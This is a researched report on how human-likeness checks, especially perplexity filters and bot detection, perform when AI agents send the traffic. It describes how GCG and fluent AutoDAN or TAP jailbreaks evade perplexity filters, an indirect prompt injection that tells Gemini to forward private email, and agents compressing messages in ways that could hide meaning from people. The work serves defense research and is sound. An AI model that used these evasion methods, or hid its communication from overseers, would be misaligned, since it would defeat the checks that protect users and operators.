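# Safety Defenses That Assume a Human Sender, and What Happens When AI Agents Send the Traffic

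## How human-likeness came to stand for good faith

Companies that run websites, AI models and other online services cannot see who is sending them requests. To keep out spam, fraud and attacks, many of them look for signs that the sender is a person, such as text that reads like ordinary language, a solved puzzle, a pointer that moves as if by hand, or requests that come no faster than someone could click. Human-likeness, in this sense, is any measurable property that people usually show and that a defense treats as a sign of a legitimate sender. Engineers built these defenses when honest senders were mostly people and dishonest ones often used crude programs.

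AI agents fit neither description. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions through software, such as browsing, calling tools or messaging other agents. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trip: a chatbot can write the plan, while an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. An honest agent doing this for a customer looks like a program, while a dishonest one can look human by writing fluent prose, using a normal browser and working slowly.

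### Where agents send their traffic

Agent traffic means the requests and messages that agents send, whether to websites, to tools or to one another.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes how an agent operates a website in a loop. Software sends the model the current page's underlying code, an annotated screenshot, or both. The model replies with an action, such as clicking or typing. An automation program carries out the action in a real browser, and the loop repeats. Some products run the browser in a data center. Others run on the user's own computer, as a browser extension or as a complete browser such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. The researchers tested seven agents on a purpose-built site. All seven booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum, typically within three minutes per task.

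AI companies use crawlers to copy pages in bulk for training, to build a search index, or to look something up when a user asks a question. Crawlers fetch pages but don't fill in forms or press buttons as agents do. Traffic statistics often count the two together.

An agent can also skip the web page and call a program directly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic proposed in November 2024, is a common format for agents to send requests to tools and data sources and receive answers. The July release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) give the example of a search for otters. The request is a few lines of JSON, a notation for structured data, that list the method, the tool, the search term and the calling software. It doesn't resemble a message from one person to another, but nothing about it is suspicious. The project counts close to half a billion downloads a month of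 its main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold rise this year. Downloads track how often developers and their build systems install the kits, so they are a poor guide to how many calls agents make.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, standardizes how one agent finds another, delegates a task to it and gets the result back. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), A2A connects agents to each other across organizational boundaries, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects them to internal tools and data. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains that an agent publishes an agent card, a small file that lists its skills, its address and how to authenticate. Another agent then sends it messages about a task, which may contain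 text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. Neither agent sees the other's tools, memory or model. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, already uses A2A to hand tasks to the agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

### The shared argument, premise by premise

An agent that receives a message from a stranger is in much the same position as a web server. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), by the large network and security company Cloudflare, describes the server's situation. A server receives a request along with a network address, a self-reported browser name, and some technical details of the connection. None of this proves who sent the request, because web clients are "unauthenticated by default". The server also cannot tell whether the page will be shown to a reader or stored in a database.

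Site owners therefore rely on inference. According to Cloudflare, what the industry calls human detection detects patterns that people produce when they use keyboards, screens and browsers. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a paper on verifying agents, describes how Cloudflare's own product combines known software fingerprints, checks that run in the visitor's browser and machine-learning models to produce a bot score, which estimates how likely a request is to be automated. A site may also set an explicit challenge and admit "clients judged to be human".

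The reasoning has the same shape whatever property the defense examines. Call that property H.

1. Legitimate senders are human.
2. Humans show H.
3. Attackers cannot show H cheaply.

Therefore a sender without H is suspect, and a sender with H may pass.

For a filter that guards a chatbot, H, the human-like trait that the defense checks for, may be low perplexity, meaning that the text is easy for a language model to predict. For a CAPTCHA, H is a solved puzzle; for a behavioral detector, it is a mouse track that looks human; and for a rate limit, it is a modest number of requests.

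Blocking senders that lack H and admitting senders that show it rest on different assumptions. If legitimate senders are human and humans show H, then a sender without H is not legitimate, and the defense may block it. That inference assumes nothing about attackers. Admitting a sender because it shows H is justified only as long as attackers find H hard to produce. Some defenses impose the difficulty directly. Proof-of-work schemes, which *Proof-of-Agentness* also covers, make each client solve a problem that takes a lot of computation to solve and little to check, so sending a million requests takes far more computation than sending one. Human-likeness was a similar barrier, which people passed without noticing and most programs could not pass.

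The assumption that humans show H was never quite true. Cloudflare lists people whose traffic is unusual: someone with impaired vision who uses a screen reader, employees whose company routes their connections through a proxy, and an enthusiast who automates a ticket purchase for when sales open. Defenses could treat such people as exceptions while there were few of them.

Harmless agents are a bigger problem because they are legitimate senders that aren't human. Meta's Muse, for example, is a personal agent that runs in its own virtual machine in the cloud. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 99.3% of a sample of Muse's requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure, so a rule that trusts home internet connections and distrusts data centers would block nearly all of its traffic. Yet that traffic followed the daily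 rhythm of Muse's users, and 8.9% of the sampled requests went to sensitive pages such as forms, logins and shopping carts, where people send an agent to get something done. An earlier article, *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Pogorelec, 2026), notes that an authorized assistant checking an order can at first resemble a bot trying to get into the customer's account.

*Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), a study from outside the industry, measured how often defenses stop harmless automation. The study used four configurations of an automated browser to visit 10,000 websites, as scientists do when they study the web. Depending on the configuration, 7% to 15% of the visits met a soft block, in which the site responds but withholds the real page. Bot detection accounted for 82% of those blocks. The visitors were research crawlers, not agents, and the study had no human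 visitors for comparison, so the figures give only a rough sense of the problem's size.

The other half of the argument fails for capable agents, because they can appear human with little effort. Wang and colleagues give three reasons: the underlying model can reason its way through a challenge, many agents run on Google Chrome's browser engine and identify themselves by the same generic name, and agents that run on a user's own machine send their requests from a home network. Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven agents the researchers tested. All seven were doing harmless tasks, so letting them in did no damage, and a site owner might even have wanted them as customers. But an attacker can install the same software, and the bot detection will treat it the same way.

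*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, 2026) argues that AI agents are neither people nor bots of the older kind, so a detector with only those two labels must mislabel them. Cloudflare goes further and doubts that the labels matter, since "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". Cloudflare sells bot management and is developing the credentials it would like sites to check instead, but its point holds regardless, because a person typing in stolen card numbers shows every sign of being human while committing fraud.

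### What a flagged request is worth

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags or blocks a request. A false positive is a harmless input that the detector flags, and a false negative is a harmful input that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. A detector can easily avoid false negatives by flagging everything, or false positives by flagging nothing, according to lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin. Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore the system or switch it off, according to the same notes.

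Two more quantities decide what an alarm is worth. The base rate is the share of all requests that are abusive. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are abusive. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of abuse that the detector flags, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

precision = *b·d* / (*b·d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*).

When *b* is small, the term with *f* dominates the denominator. This is why *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) found that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits the performance of an intrusion detector. Attacks are rare, so a small error rate on the much larger volume of harmless traffic produces more alarms than the attacks do.

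A hypothetical example shows how agents change this arithmetic. A site receives one million requests, 10,000 (1%) of them abusive. Its detector flags 95% of the abusive requests and 1% of harmless requests from people. At first, people send all 990,000 harmless requests. Then agents begin sending half of them, and the detector flags 30% of the agents' harmless requests because agents lack the human properties it checks for.

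| | All harmless senders are people | Half the harmless requests come from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests flagged | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Human requests flagged | 9,900 | 4,950 |
| Harmless agent requests flagged | 0 | 148,500 |
| Precision | about 49% | about 6% |

About 16 in 17 alarms are now false, up from about half, even though the attackers have done nothing new and the detector is as accurate with people as before. To bring the share of correct alarms back to 49%, the detector would have to flag agents as rarely as it flags people, at 1%.

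Raising the threshold would spare some of the agents but let more abuse through. More abuse may get through anyway if attackers also switch to agents. If those agents look human enough that the detector catches only half the abuse, it will miss 5,000 abusive requests per million, up from 500, and precision will fall to about 3%.

### How much traffic comes from agents

Whether a site is close to the second column depends on how many of its visitors are agents. Nearly every published count comes from a company that sells bot detection or traffic management and so benefits when customers worry about bots. The counts also measure different things.

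Cloudflare's June 2026 figure for automated traffic of all kinds is the highest, at 57.5% of webpage requests. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports it alongside 53% from the French technology group Thales, whose report (Thales, 2026) covers traffic in 2025. DataDome, another vendor, reports only 26.5% for the year to June 2026, across more than 75,000 customer sites. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) explains most of the gap. Cloudflare measures at the edge of the network, where all traffic arrives, while about 60% of DataDome's customers sit behind a delivery network that has already filtered out some bots.

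A count from late November falls between these. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, found that bots made up 44% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days. Packer's detection service registers only visitors whose software runs JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive, so it misses the simplest bots, which just download the page. Cloudflare's figure includes those bots. Cloudflare's figure for JSON data requests, which is a closer match, was 39% when Packer looked it up.

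Agents are a far smaller group, though loose wording hides this. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear announce on Cloudflare's behalf that "agent traffic" has crossed a historic threshold, but their figure covers all non-human traffic. Narrower counts are much lower. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, reports that the data firm 51Degrees attributes 13% of web traffic to AI bots. In the DataDome figures that Rijo reports, people send 73.41% of requests, malicious bots 15.42%, benign bots 9.93% and "AI agents" 1.25%, and even that last category appears to include crawlers.

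DataDome's next quarterly report, as covered in Pogorelec's October article, counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, about half of them from two Meta crawlers. Browsers controlled by an agent sent 58.2 million requests in September, roughly 0.7% of the quarter's monthly average for "AI agent" requests. Packer counts only assistants that operate a real browser for a user, and puts them at 0.2% of all visitors, or about one in 300 when bots are excluded.

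DataDome's September figure was nearly five times August's, and Muse supplied a third of it despite being fully available only from September 22. HUMAN Security (2026), also a vendor, reports that traffic from agents and agentic browsers rose 7,851% during 2025, while human traffic rose 3.10%. Agent traffic started from almost nothing, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same data, notes that it remained a tiny percentage of the total. Growth rates this large reflect a new product category and are useless for extrapolation.

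In the invented example, precision falls only from 49% to 47% when one in 300 harmless requests comes from an agent. A site owner watching the overall error rate would hardly notice, although the detector would still turn away 30% of the agents. So for an ordinary website, the drop to 6% is a projection.

Agents send a much larger share of the traffic to tools and programming interfaces. Osmonbekov reports that agents now send 70% of the commands that retrieve data through the interface of Stripe, a payments company. Agents also run nearly 20% of interactive queries at Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, according to a company statement in the Model Context Protocol release notes. When agents communicate through A2A, every harmless sender is an agent, so the same detector would flag 297,000 harmless messages per million, and only about 3% of the messages it flagged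 would be harmful.

Whatever method a vendor uses to count agents, it can count only the automation that announces itself or that its detector recognizes, and it records the rest as human. Agents that run at home in an ordinary browser are the most likely to be miscounted this way. In February DataDome found that 80% of AI agents did not identify themselves properly, relying on a name that anyone can copy instead of a published address range or a cryptographic signature. DataDome's *agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far* (2026) also reports a test of the opposite error. The company visited roughly 700,000 sites under a faked ChatGPT-style name, and 79.7% let it in without a block or a challenge. Scrapers that copy a well-known agent's name make the counts too high, just as undeclared agents make them too low, and nobody knows the size of either error. Even if a detector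 recognized only one agent in seven, so that a measured share of 0.2% meant a true share of 1.4%, agents would still be a small minority on the web.

Many sites barely test their visitors. In June 2026, DataDome sent ten test bots to the homepages of heavily visited sites in 15 industries. Of the 21,491 domains sampled, 65.3% let all ten through, 2.4% stopped all ten, and the rest stopped some. DataDome sells bot protection, and a shop has less reason to guard its homepage than its other pages, so the test probably understates how many sites check visitors at login or payment. *Detecting Bot Detection* found that blocking depended on the infrastructure provider that serves a site's pages, not on the site's popularity rank. The same harmless visitor can therefore be admitted by sites that use one provider and blocked by sites that use another.

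## Ordinary language as a test: perplexity filters

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model predicts poorly. Researchers proposed it in 2023 to protect chatbots from jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce content it was trained to refuse.

### How to compute perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score a text *x* of *t* tokens, the filter looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and computes

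PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*t*) · Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁) ).

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model assigns to the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicted the tokens as well, on average, as a uniform random guess among 20 tokens would.

Suppose a text has four tokens, to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0025. One divided by 0.0025 is 400, and the fourth root of 400 is about 4.5, which is the text's perplexity. If the last token instead had a probability of 0.0001, the product would be 0.00000125, its inverse would be 800,000, and the fourth root would be about 30, so one unlikely token would raise the perplexity almost sevenfold.

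Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not whether it makes sense. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured the perplexity of some prompts that ended in 20 exclamation marks. The values were below 18, presumably because a model assigns a high probability to another exclamation mark after a few in a row.

The score also depends on the model that computes it. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues had five chatbots score the same harmless instructions, and set every threshold by the same rule. The filter flagged 11% of the instructions when Vicuna computed the scores, but under 3% when Falcon did. An operator therefore has to set a new threshold when the scoring model changes.

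### Gibberish suffixes

The filter was a response to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. The attacker takes a request that a chatbot would refuse and adds a suffix, typically 20 tokens long. A program then searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to start complying. It starts with filler. At each of hundreds of steps, it uses the model's gradients (the signals used to adjust a model during training) to guess which token swaps might help, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. Computing gradients requires an open model, but suffixes found on open models also worked on closed ones such as ChatGPT.

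This search doesn't select for readability, so the suffix is usually a jumble of word fragments, code and punctuation. Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 such prompts. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all had a perplexity above 200, excluding those that still ended in the exclamation marks the program starts from.

The researchers compared the attacks with about 175,000 harmless prompts, some of which had perplexity scores ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these harmless prompts were very short, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. The best single threshold was close to 1,000, but the researchers concluded that a filter using only a threshold would risk turning away many legitimate users.

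To address this problem, they trained a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length in tokens. A suffix attack is never very short, because it contains a complete request plus the suffix. The classifier can therefore pass a single strange word and still flag a long prompt with the same perplexity. On a measure that counts missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, the classifier scored 94.2%, against 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000. It caught 355 of the 359 gibberish attacks in the test set.

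### From whole prompts to windows and tokens

Perplexity is an average, so an attacker can lower it by surrounding the suffix with ordinary text. For example, a prompt might contain 180 tokens of normal prose with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 1,000. Because the averaging is done on the logarithms, the prompt's overall perplexity is exp(0.9 · ln 20 + 0.1 · ln 1,000), or about 30, which is well within the range of harmless text.

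Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which cuts the text into chunks of ten tokens and flags the whole prompt if any chunk scores above a threshold. In the example, a chunk inside the suffix scores about 1,000 however much prose comes before it. The researchers set the threshold at the highest score in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. A direct request for something dangerous therefore passes the filter by design, and the model has to refuse it.

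The plain and windowed filters both stopped nearly all standard GCG attacks. The researchers then adapted the attack by making its search reward low perplexity as well as compliance. With a small weight on perplexity, the attack nearly always got past the plain filter but got past the windowed one only about a fifth of the time. With a larger weight, it stopped working as a jailbreak. Shorter suffixes did somewhat better. At ten tokens, 52% of attacks succeeded against the model and 32% passed the windowed filter, compared with 32% and 17% at 20 tokens. So in 2023, for this attack, the assumption that attackers can't easily look human was roughly true.

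The windowed filter also flagged about 9% of harmless instructions, compared with 6% for the plain filter. Jain and colleagues thought that dropping one in ten legitimate requests "would be untenable", and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defenses instead of rejecting them.

A window also needs a fixed length, and no length suits every case. A long window mixes the suffix with the ordinary text around it, while a short one reacts to any rare word. Later detectors score individual tokens instead. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines each token's probability with information about its neighbors, since the tokens of an attack tend to sit together. The output can be displayed as a heatmap showing which part of the prompt looks suspicious.

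Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, keep a running total instead. They use entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before it sees that token. Their detector works in three steps:

1. It measures the entropy at each token of the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions, and takes the median and the typical spread as a baseline.
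2. For each token *t* of the user's message, it computes *Z*ₜ, the distance of the entropy from the median in units of that spread.
3. It updates the total, *W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ), and raises an alarm when *W* crosses a threshold.

In ordinary text the entropy moves above and below the baseline, so the total keeps returning to zero. If each token of a 20-token suffix is half a unit above the baseline, no single token stands out, but together they add 10 to the total.

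Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 1,012 attacks, most of them from methods that aim for fluent text, and 1,012 harmless prompts. They chose harmless prompts with about the same perplexity as the fluent attacks, so perplexity over the whole prompt could do no better than chance. They report F1, which combines precision and the share of attacks caught, where 1 is perfect. Across six models, the running total scored 0.77 to 0.85, and the best window for each model scored 0.74 to 0.83. The running total's improvement over the best window was 0.08 on one model and almost nothing on another.

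The running total seems to matter more than the switch to entropy. On the one model where the researchers compared the two signals, a running total of ordinary log-probabilities did even better than one of entropy, at 0.87 against 0.82. The detector was also better at locating the attack within the prompt. About 80% of its alarms on that model were inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windows. All six models were small and several years behind current ones.

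### Attacks that read normally

These refinements make a filter better at finding a stretch of text that the model predicts poorly. Many jailbreaks have no such stretch. A person who asks a chatbot to play a chemist who follows no rules is writing ordinary prose, and the harm lies in the request. Alon and Kamfonas had already found in 2023 that their classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set.

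In *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested the point on a larger scale. They ran 100 jailbreak prompts on six open-weight models on a local workstation, without any AI company's moderation. The prompts came mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, and relied on role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. For each of six defenses, they wrote down the assumption behind it and predicted the results if it was false. For the perplexity filter, they predicted almost no detections at any threshold.

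The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, which are 600 prompt-model pairs each counted at five thresholds. The 346 successful jailbreaks that passed through it therefore amount to roughly 69 distinct ones, about nine in ten of them on two of the models. The filter compared token ratios in a ten-token window, so the result doesn't directly test Alon and Kamfonas's classifier. Still, its failure to flag anything at any of the five thresholds is strong evidence that these prompts aren't unusual by its measure.

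Pratap and colleagues go further and say that such attacks score at or below the range of harmless text, but they didn't measure this because they ran no harmless traffic through the filter. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) makes a similar comparison for documents that an attacker plants in the sources an AI system searches. Among financial texts, the planted documents had a mean perplexity of 11.4 and the genuine ones 20.1, so a filter would have flagged the genuine documents first. In two sets of general-knowledge texts, the perplexities of planted and genuine documents overlapped heavily.

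A human author isn't necessary either. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, attacked groups of agents that debate a question before settling on an answer. The attacker knows the model behind only one of the agents. The researchers' program simulates a debate between that agent and a stubborn copy of it, and searches for a suffix that makes the agent stick to the attacker's answer. In the main task, the attacker tries to get the whole group to call a harmful request safe.

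Liu and colleagues ran this search with GCG and also with AutoDAN, a method that evolves readable prompts by repeatedly recombining and rewording the best candidates. They then measured perplexity and set a filter's threshold at 350:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plainly worded requests, with no attack added | about 5.6 to 320 |
| Attacks made with AutoDAN | 12 to 270 |
| Attacks made with GCG | mostly above 6,000 |

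The filter works well against GCG but fails against AutoDAN. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a threshold low enough to catch even the highest-scoring AutoDAN attack, at 270, would also flag some of the plain requests. To catch all the AutoDAN attacks, the filter would have to flag nearly everything above 12.

Fluent attacks sometimes worked almost as well as unreadable ones. When the known agent debated with Llama 3, GCG's unreadable strings succeeded 97% of the time and AutoDAN's fluent text succeeded 94% of the time. With Llama 2, the figures were 58% and 56%. With Mistral, however, AutoDAN succeeded only 6% of the time, compared with 20% for GCG. The lower success rate that Jain and colleagues found for fluent attacks in 2023 was therefore partly due to the search method they tested.

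*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on Google's Gemini that are closer to what an agent faces at work. In these attacks, called prompt injections, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads. For example, a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one of them contains instructions to forward private data to the attacker. The researchers ran the retrieved content through a perplexity filter set to flag 1% of harmless content. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

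One of the three attack methods, Beam Search, produces random-looking tokens, and the filter had caught most of its output in earlier tests. The other two write natural language, with no notable spikes in perplexity. One of these, TAP, generally needed the fewest queries to the model and was also among the most successful. Writing normally should be easier when a language model writes the attack, because language models are built to produce probable text.

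### What the filter is still good for

In fairness, the filter was meant only to catch gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas state in their list of contributions that their approach fails on human-written jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues accept this, and call their result "a deployment failure rather than a design failure". But descriptions of the filter tend to omit this limit. For example, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (October 2026) lists perplexity filtering among the proposed defenses against jailbreaks and describes it as detecting adversarial inputs by their unusual token probabilities. An operator who installs the filter after reading that description may think it covers jailbreaks in general.

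For agents, the most important concession in the reply is that low perplexity is almost no evidence that a sender means well. High perplexity may justify a closer look at a message, but a system should never relax its other checks because a message reads normally.

Shi and colleagues expect the perplexity filter to add little or no computation, because a model already computes token probabilities when it reads a prompt. The filter can also force attackers to give up the crudest automated methods. A related filter, in *Broken-Token* (2025), catches messages in cipher or other encodings by counting characters per token. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives common strings their own token but breaks encoded text into many short ones, so encoded text has fewer characters per token. This filter needs only the tokenizer, not a language model.

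Better training has reduced the need for a perplexity filter, however. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of prompt injection, which mostly stopped Beam Search, an attack that such a filter can catch. Beam Search's success rate fell from 75% against Gemini 2.0 to 4% in a test involving emails, and from 99% to zero in one involving calendar events. The training did much less against TAP, which a perplexity filter can't catch and which still succeeded 54% of the time in the email test and 95% in the calendar test.

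The most practical remaining use of perplexity filters may be to decide which prompts need a check that uses more computation. Alshaalan and Rodrigues placed their detector in front of Llama Guard, a separate language model that judges whether a prompt is harmful, and passed on only the prompts that scored high enough. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4% of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard with no loss in F1. The best windowed filter avoided 18%.

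But every attack in that stream had a machine-optimized suffix. A human-written jailbreak could score low on the statistical detector and skip Llama Guard, which classifies prompts by meaning and might have caught it. An operator can avoid this by sending every prompt to Llama Guard and using the detector as an additional alarm, but then the detector saves no Llama Guard calls. It also adds false positives, which are likely to be worse for agents than for people because code, web addresses and structured data can score high even when harmless.

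## Messages that agents write for each other

A perplexity filter works best when harmless messages read like human writing. Agents have reasons to write differently when only other agents will read their messages. Some of these messages are labeled records that people can still follow easily. Others are progressively less like prose, ranging from formats that two agents agree on, to text condensed into abbreviations and symbols, to numbers alone.

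### Why agents drift away from prose

The main reason is cost. Providers charge by the token, and in many systems every message joins a shared history that each later agent rereads. If ten agents in turn each add 500 tokens, they write 5,000 tokens but read 22,500 tokens of one another's messages. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats messages between agents as a separate cost category, alongside the user's prompt and the model's reasoning. It also reports that weekly volume on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, grew from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. Those totals include every kind of use, but the paper attributes much of the growth to agents.

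Prose is also slow. Liu (2026) explains in *Beyond Tokens* that the sender has to produce a message one token at a time, and the receiver then has to process all of it again. Much of the message may be politeness, hedging and repetition. A phrase like "the previous step" can also be ambiguous, so the receiver has to work out which step the sender meant. Cost and speed are enough to explain the formats described here, though an agent could also abandon prose to hide its meaning from people.

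### Records and agreed formats

A record with fixed fields is the smallest departure from prose. In *What Should Agents Say?*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) first compared five common ways for an agent to pass on its work: everything it wrote, a naturally shorter answer, the conclusion alone, a brief summary, or only the finished product, such as a plan. None was best in every setting. Passing on everything used many tokens and rarely gave the best results. Passing on only the conclusion worked fairly well when the agents had fixed roles in a sequence, but badly when two agents each held half the evidence and needed to see what the other had found.

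Their own format, PACT, has three fields: the action the sender took or wants next, the evidence behind it, and the result. An agent can still reason at length in private, but only these fields enter the shared history. PACT used 38.7% fewer tokens on average than three other ways of organizing the conversation, with similar or better results.

In a question-answering test with the evidence split between two agents, agents that sent all three fields scored 69.9 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Agents that sent only the result scored 64.3 and, surprisingly, used 12.9% more tokens.

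Huang and colleagues also added the format to two coding tools, OpenHands and SWE-agent, and ran both on 500 real software problems. OpenHands solved 115 problems with the format and 97 without it, and used 10% fewer tokens per solved problem. SWE-agent read half as many tokens with the format but solved 121 problems instead of 128. In both tools, the added software deleted the agent's free-form prose from earlier turns and kept a short summary, the tool calls and their results. A person can read what remains, and software can check that each field is present.

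Two agents can also agree on a format themselves. In Agora, a protocol that Marro and colleagues proposed in 2024, agents can write down a format in a shared document and then follow it for messages they exchange often, while still using ordinary language for rare ones. A filter's designer can't know such a format in advance, because the agents create it only when they need it.

### Compressed text: the BabelTele study

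Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, investigated how far text can move from prose while a language model can still understand it. They call the result BabelTele. It requires no training and no access to a model's internals, only a prompt. The prompt tells the model that its reader is "another equally intelligent LLM" and gives four instructions:

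1. Ignore the grammar of any single language, and take the most informative word from any of them.
2. Replace conjunctions and long sentences with emoji, mathematical symbols and punctuation where useful.
3. Make sure that any language model can understand the output without a codebook.
4. Keep all information and details.

In one example, a compressed Chinese court judgment mixes English abbreviations with Chinese legal terms and uses Greek letters for the parties. The entry "Main cert done, indiv=⊘" means the main title certificate was finished but the individual one wasn't.

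To test whether people and models could understand such text, the researchers took ten long passages with three multiple-choice questions each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a summary and a BabelTele version of every passage. Paid university students answered fewer questions correctly from BabelTele than from the originals and found it harder. Gemini's accuracy stayed high. The comparison somewhat favors Gemini because it was reading its own compressed text, and 30 questions is a small test.

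The researchers also measured the same passages' perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. Under Llama-3-8B, the originals averaged 9.63, the summaries 11.32 and BabelTele 176.60. For each of the eight scoring models, BabelTele's average was between 109 and 301, while neither the originals nor the summaries averaged above 16. Shortening a text therefore raises its perplexity only slightly if the result is still prose.

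Larger tests measured how much meaning survives compression. Zhu and colleagues report that BabelTele keeps 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length. They measured this by dividing a model's accuracy at answering questions from the compressed text by its accuracy with the original. The 99.5% figure matches the best pairs of models in a test with 214 questions. Claude answered 94.86% correctly from the originals and 94.39%, one question fewer, from text compressed by GPT-5.4 or by Claude itself. Other pairs did much worse. When DeepSeek read text that Kimi had compressed, its accuracy fell from 94.4% to 69.6%, which is 74% of its accuracy with the originals.

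Badly compressed text also makes the model reading it use more reasoning tokens, which can offset the tokens saved by shortening the message. DeepSeek averaged 473 reasoning tokens per answer with the original texts and 2,493 with Kimi's compressed versions. Claude's average rose only from 116 to 138 with GPT-5.4's compressed versions.

In the test closest to real agent traffic, two agents carried out research tasks and compressed the messages they sent each other. When both agents ran on Gemini, they used 39% fewer tokens and achieved 96.6% of their score with uncompressed messages. When one ran on Gemini and the other on GPT-5.4, they used 44% fewer tokens and achieved 99.7% of their uncompressed score. An operator who pays for millions of such messages would have good reason to consider the format.

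### What a perplexity filter would do with it

Whether a filter flags BabelTele depends on its threshold, and published thresholds vary widely. Alon and Kamfonas used 1,000 for text scored by GPT-2. Liu, Zhao and colleagues used 350 in their study of debating agents. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports that a filter with a threshold of 1,000 misses attacks whose wording resembles ordinary instructions.

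*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each of four models, at the level that one in ten of 5,000 real chat requests in English exceeded. The results range from 245 for Mistral-7B to 536 for Qwen2.5-7B. Two of the four models also appear in the BabelTele study, which allows a rough comparison:

| Scoring model | Original passages | BabelTele | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
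| Llama-3-8B | 9.63 | 176.60 | 378 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.43 | 209.30 | 536 |

The average BabelTele passage would pass both filters, but their thresholds are loose, probably because many chat requests are very short and short texts often score high. A threshold of 350 would also let through all the readable AutoDAN attacks that Liu, Zhao and colleagues measured, which scored 12 to 270.

If the threshold were lowered to 100, the filter would flag the typical harmless BabelTele message, because all eight BabelTele averages are above 100. Ordinary prose would still pass easily, but the filter would still miss every AutoDAN attack that scored below 100. No threshold separates harmless compressed messages from readable attacks, because the attacks tend to have lower perplexity.

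This is an inference, because Zhu and colleagues tested no filter and the attack scores and BabelTele scores come from separate studies. A threshold set for one scoring model can't be used with another, since the same BabelTele text averages 109 under DeepSeek V4 Pro and 301 under Qwen3-8B. The table also compares averages over long passages with thresholds for chat requests, and single short messages could score much higher or lower. Shi and colleagues add that one threshold may not suit prompts on different topics, even with the same scoring model.

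Compression also makes it harder to detect the gibberish that perplexity filters catch best. In the earlier example, a short suffix with a perplexity of 1,000 raised a prose prompt's perplexity from 20 to about 30. If the prompt were in BabelTele instead, the suffix would raise its perplexity from 177 to about 210, a smaller proportional increase. A filter that scores ten-token windows can still find the suffix, but it has to distinguish 1,000 from an average of 177 instead of 20, and some harmless windows will score well above 177.

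Alshaalan and Rodrigues's running total would probably have the opposite problem. Its baseline comes from the system prompt, which is usually prose. If BabelTele keeps the model's uncertainty above that baseline, the total will climb throughout a harmless message and trigger an alarm.

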